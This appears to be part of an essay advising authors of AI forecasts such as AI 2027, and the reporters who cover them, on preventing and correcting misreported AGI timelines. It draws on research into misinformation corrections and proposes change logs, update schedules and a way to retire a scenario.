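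Baum prefers prevention because corrections often fail to remove a false belief. In some early experiments, participants read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire, then learned that no such chemicals had been present. They could repeat the correction accurately, yet they still cited the chemicals when explaining the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. Baum also feared a "backfire effect", in which hearing that a claim is false strengthens belief in it. Baum therefore advised people to avoid messages of the form "X is false", especially for an inattentive audience.

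These reasons suggest that correction will be difficult, but they do not show that prevention works. Baum acknowledges that his ideas for prevention are more speculative than those for correction, because researchers had studied prevention much less.

His definition of misinformation is also broader than misreading. It covers any claim that later turns out to be false, so when experts disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, one side must be spreading misinformation without knowing it. An author can correct a misreading more easily, because anyone can check what Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was in April 2025, even though nobody can yet prove when AGI will arrive.

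### Later research on corrections

Later studies support part of Baum's argument. In 2020 Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies, with 6,527 participants, of how misinformation continues to influence people after it is corrected. On average, corrections did not entirely remove its effect, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of about 0.05).

The evidence that corrections backfire has weakened considerably. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people, and reported in 2019 that none made people believe a falsehood more strongly. In 2021 they published experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain, where fact-checks reduced false beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. An author can therefore state the error when she corrects it,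 as long as she also explains what is true.

In these experiments, the researchers made sure that participants saw a correction, so the results do not show that publishing one fixes most of the damage. Suppose five newspapers, each with a million readers, misreport a forecast. If the author's reply reaches 2 per cent of those readers and convinces 60 per cent of that group, it corrects 60,000 people. If clearer figures on her website had led one of the five reporters to get the story right, a million readers would have avoided the mistake. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the small reach of corrections is a better reason to prefer prevention than the risk of backfire, since corrections work fairly well on people who read them.

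The same reasoning favours asking the newspaper to correct its own article, since later readers will look there. Baum's second strategy, damaging reputations, could make this harder. He warns that public criticism can spoil a useful relationship, and a reporter whom an author has mocked online may be slower to admit a mistake. An author should usually write privately first and publish her complaint if that fails.

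### The reporter's share

Even with clearer figures, reporters have their own duty to check. The code of Britain's press regulator, IPSO, requires members such as the Daily Mirror to take care not to publish headlines that the article does not support. They must also correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. Not every British newspaper belongs to IPSO, and American outlets set their own rules, but the same standard would be reasonable for all of them.

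A reporter covering a revised forecast could avoid all three of the January mistakes by asking its author, "When do you think there is a 50 per cent chance of this, and what was your answer last time?" The question makes clear whose forecast it is, uses the same measure for both dates and shows that the forecast is uncertain. She should then ask what the forecast assumes about governments, and report it if the author cannot answer quickly.

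Reporters also choose which revisions to cover. An outlet that reports that a forecast has moved later should also report when it moves earlier by a similar amount, or at least add a line to the old article. Otherwise its readers will learn about changes in only one direction, even if every article is accurate.

### A procedure for authors

Authors should start a dated change log on the day they publish. Each entry should give the old wording or figure, the new one and the reason for the change. The log is also a natural place to record the disagreements behind a revision, which a commenter on the January clarification thought would be more interesting than the new dates. Entries should be labelled as new evidence, a new judgement, a corrected error, or a new definition or condition, because a reader who sees only that a date has moved cannot tell whether the world changed or the authors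 had made a mistake. AI 2027's forecasts have changed in all four ways.

Scenario authors also need one short page of their current views, with a permanent address and a link from the top of the scenario. It should show each author's median year and most likely year for each milestone next to the previous figures, and state what the forecasts assume. Model results belong on a different page, or under a heading stating that they are not anyone's personal forecast.

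Announcing update dates in advance helps because readers are less suspicious of a change if they know one may come every three months. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, was reportedly angry when Kokotajlo's dates moved later, and authors who expect that reaction may be tempted to leave an old figure unchanged. The AI Futures Project tentatively adopted a quarterly schedule in April, but its next update was late, partly because the authors were busy finishing AI 2040. A group that cannot keep to a quarterly schedule should promise two updates a year instead.

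Reporters should have the name, email address and telephone number of someone who can answer within a few hours. That person should also keep a list of the intermediaries with the largest audiences, including video makers, and write to each of them by name when they get something wrong. The request should include a replacement sentence that an editor can paste in. For one of the January articles, it might have read:

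> Your article compares 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo considered the most likely year for AGI, with a result from a computer model that used Eli Lifland's settings. Could you replace the comparison with this sentence? "Kokotajlo now thinks there is an even chance of AGI by the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than he thought in April 2025."

An author who asks an editor for a correction should say which errors are her fault, and she should correct those on her own page before sending the request. She should not ask for changes to a reporter's opinion of the scenario. If the editor refuses, she can record the request and the answer in the change log, where other reporters will find them.

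Finally, authors should decide before publication when they will retire the scenario, because they will find it harder to be impartial once it is famous. They could retire it as a forecast when every author gives its central event less than a 5 per cent chance of happening within a year of the date in the story, or when events contradict something the rest of the plot depends on. A delay alone need not meet the second condition. AI 2027's story may still be useful at three quarters of its original speed, but its chapter on China needs a note saying that the events it describes did not happen on time.

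When authors retire a scenario, they should leave the text where it is. If they deleted it, copies would survive, but readers could no longer check the authors' record or their critics' claims against the original. The authors can put a dated notice above the title: "We no longer think that events are likely to follow this course. We have kept the text unchanged so that you can see what we got wrong." They should link the notice to their current views and tell the intermediaries on their list, some of whom will still be showing the old story to new audiences.
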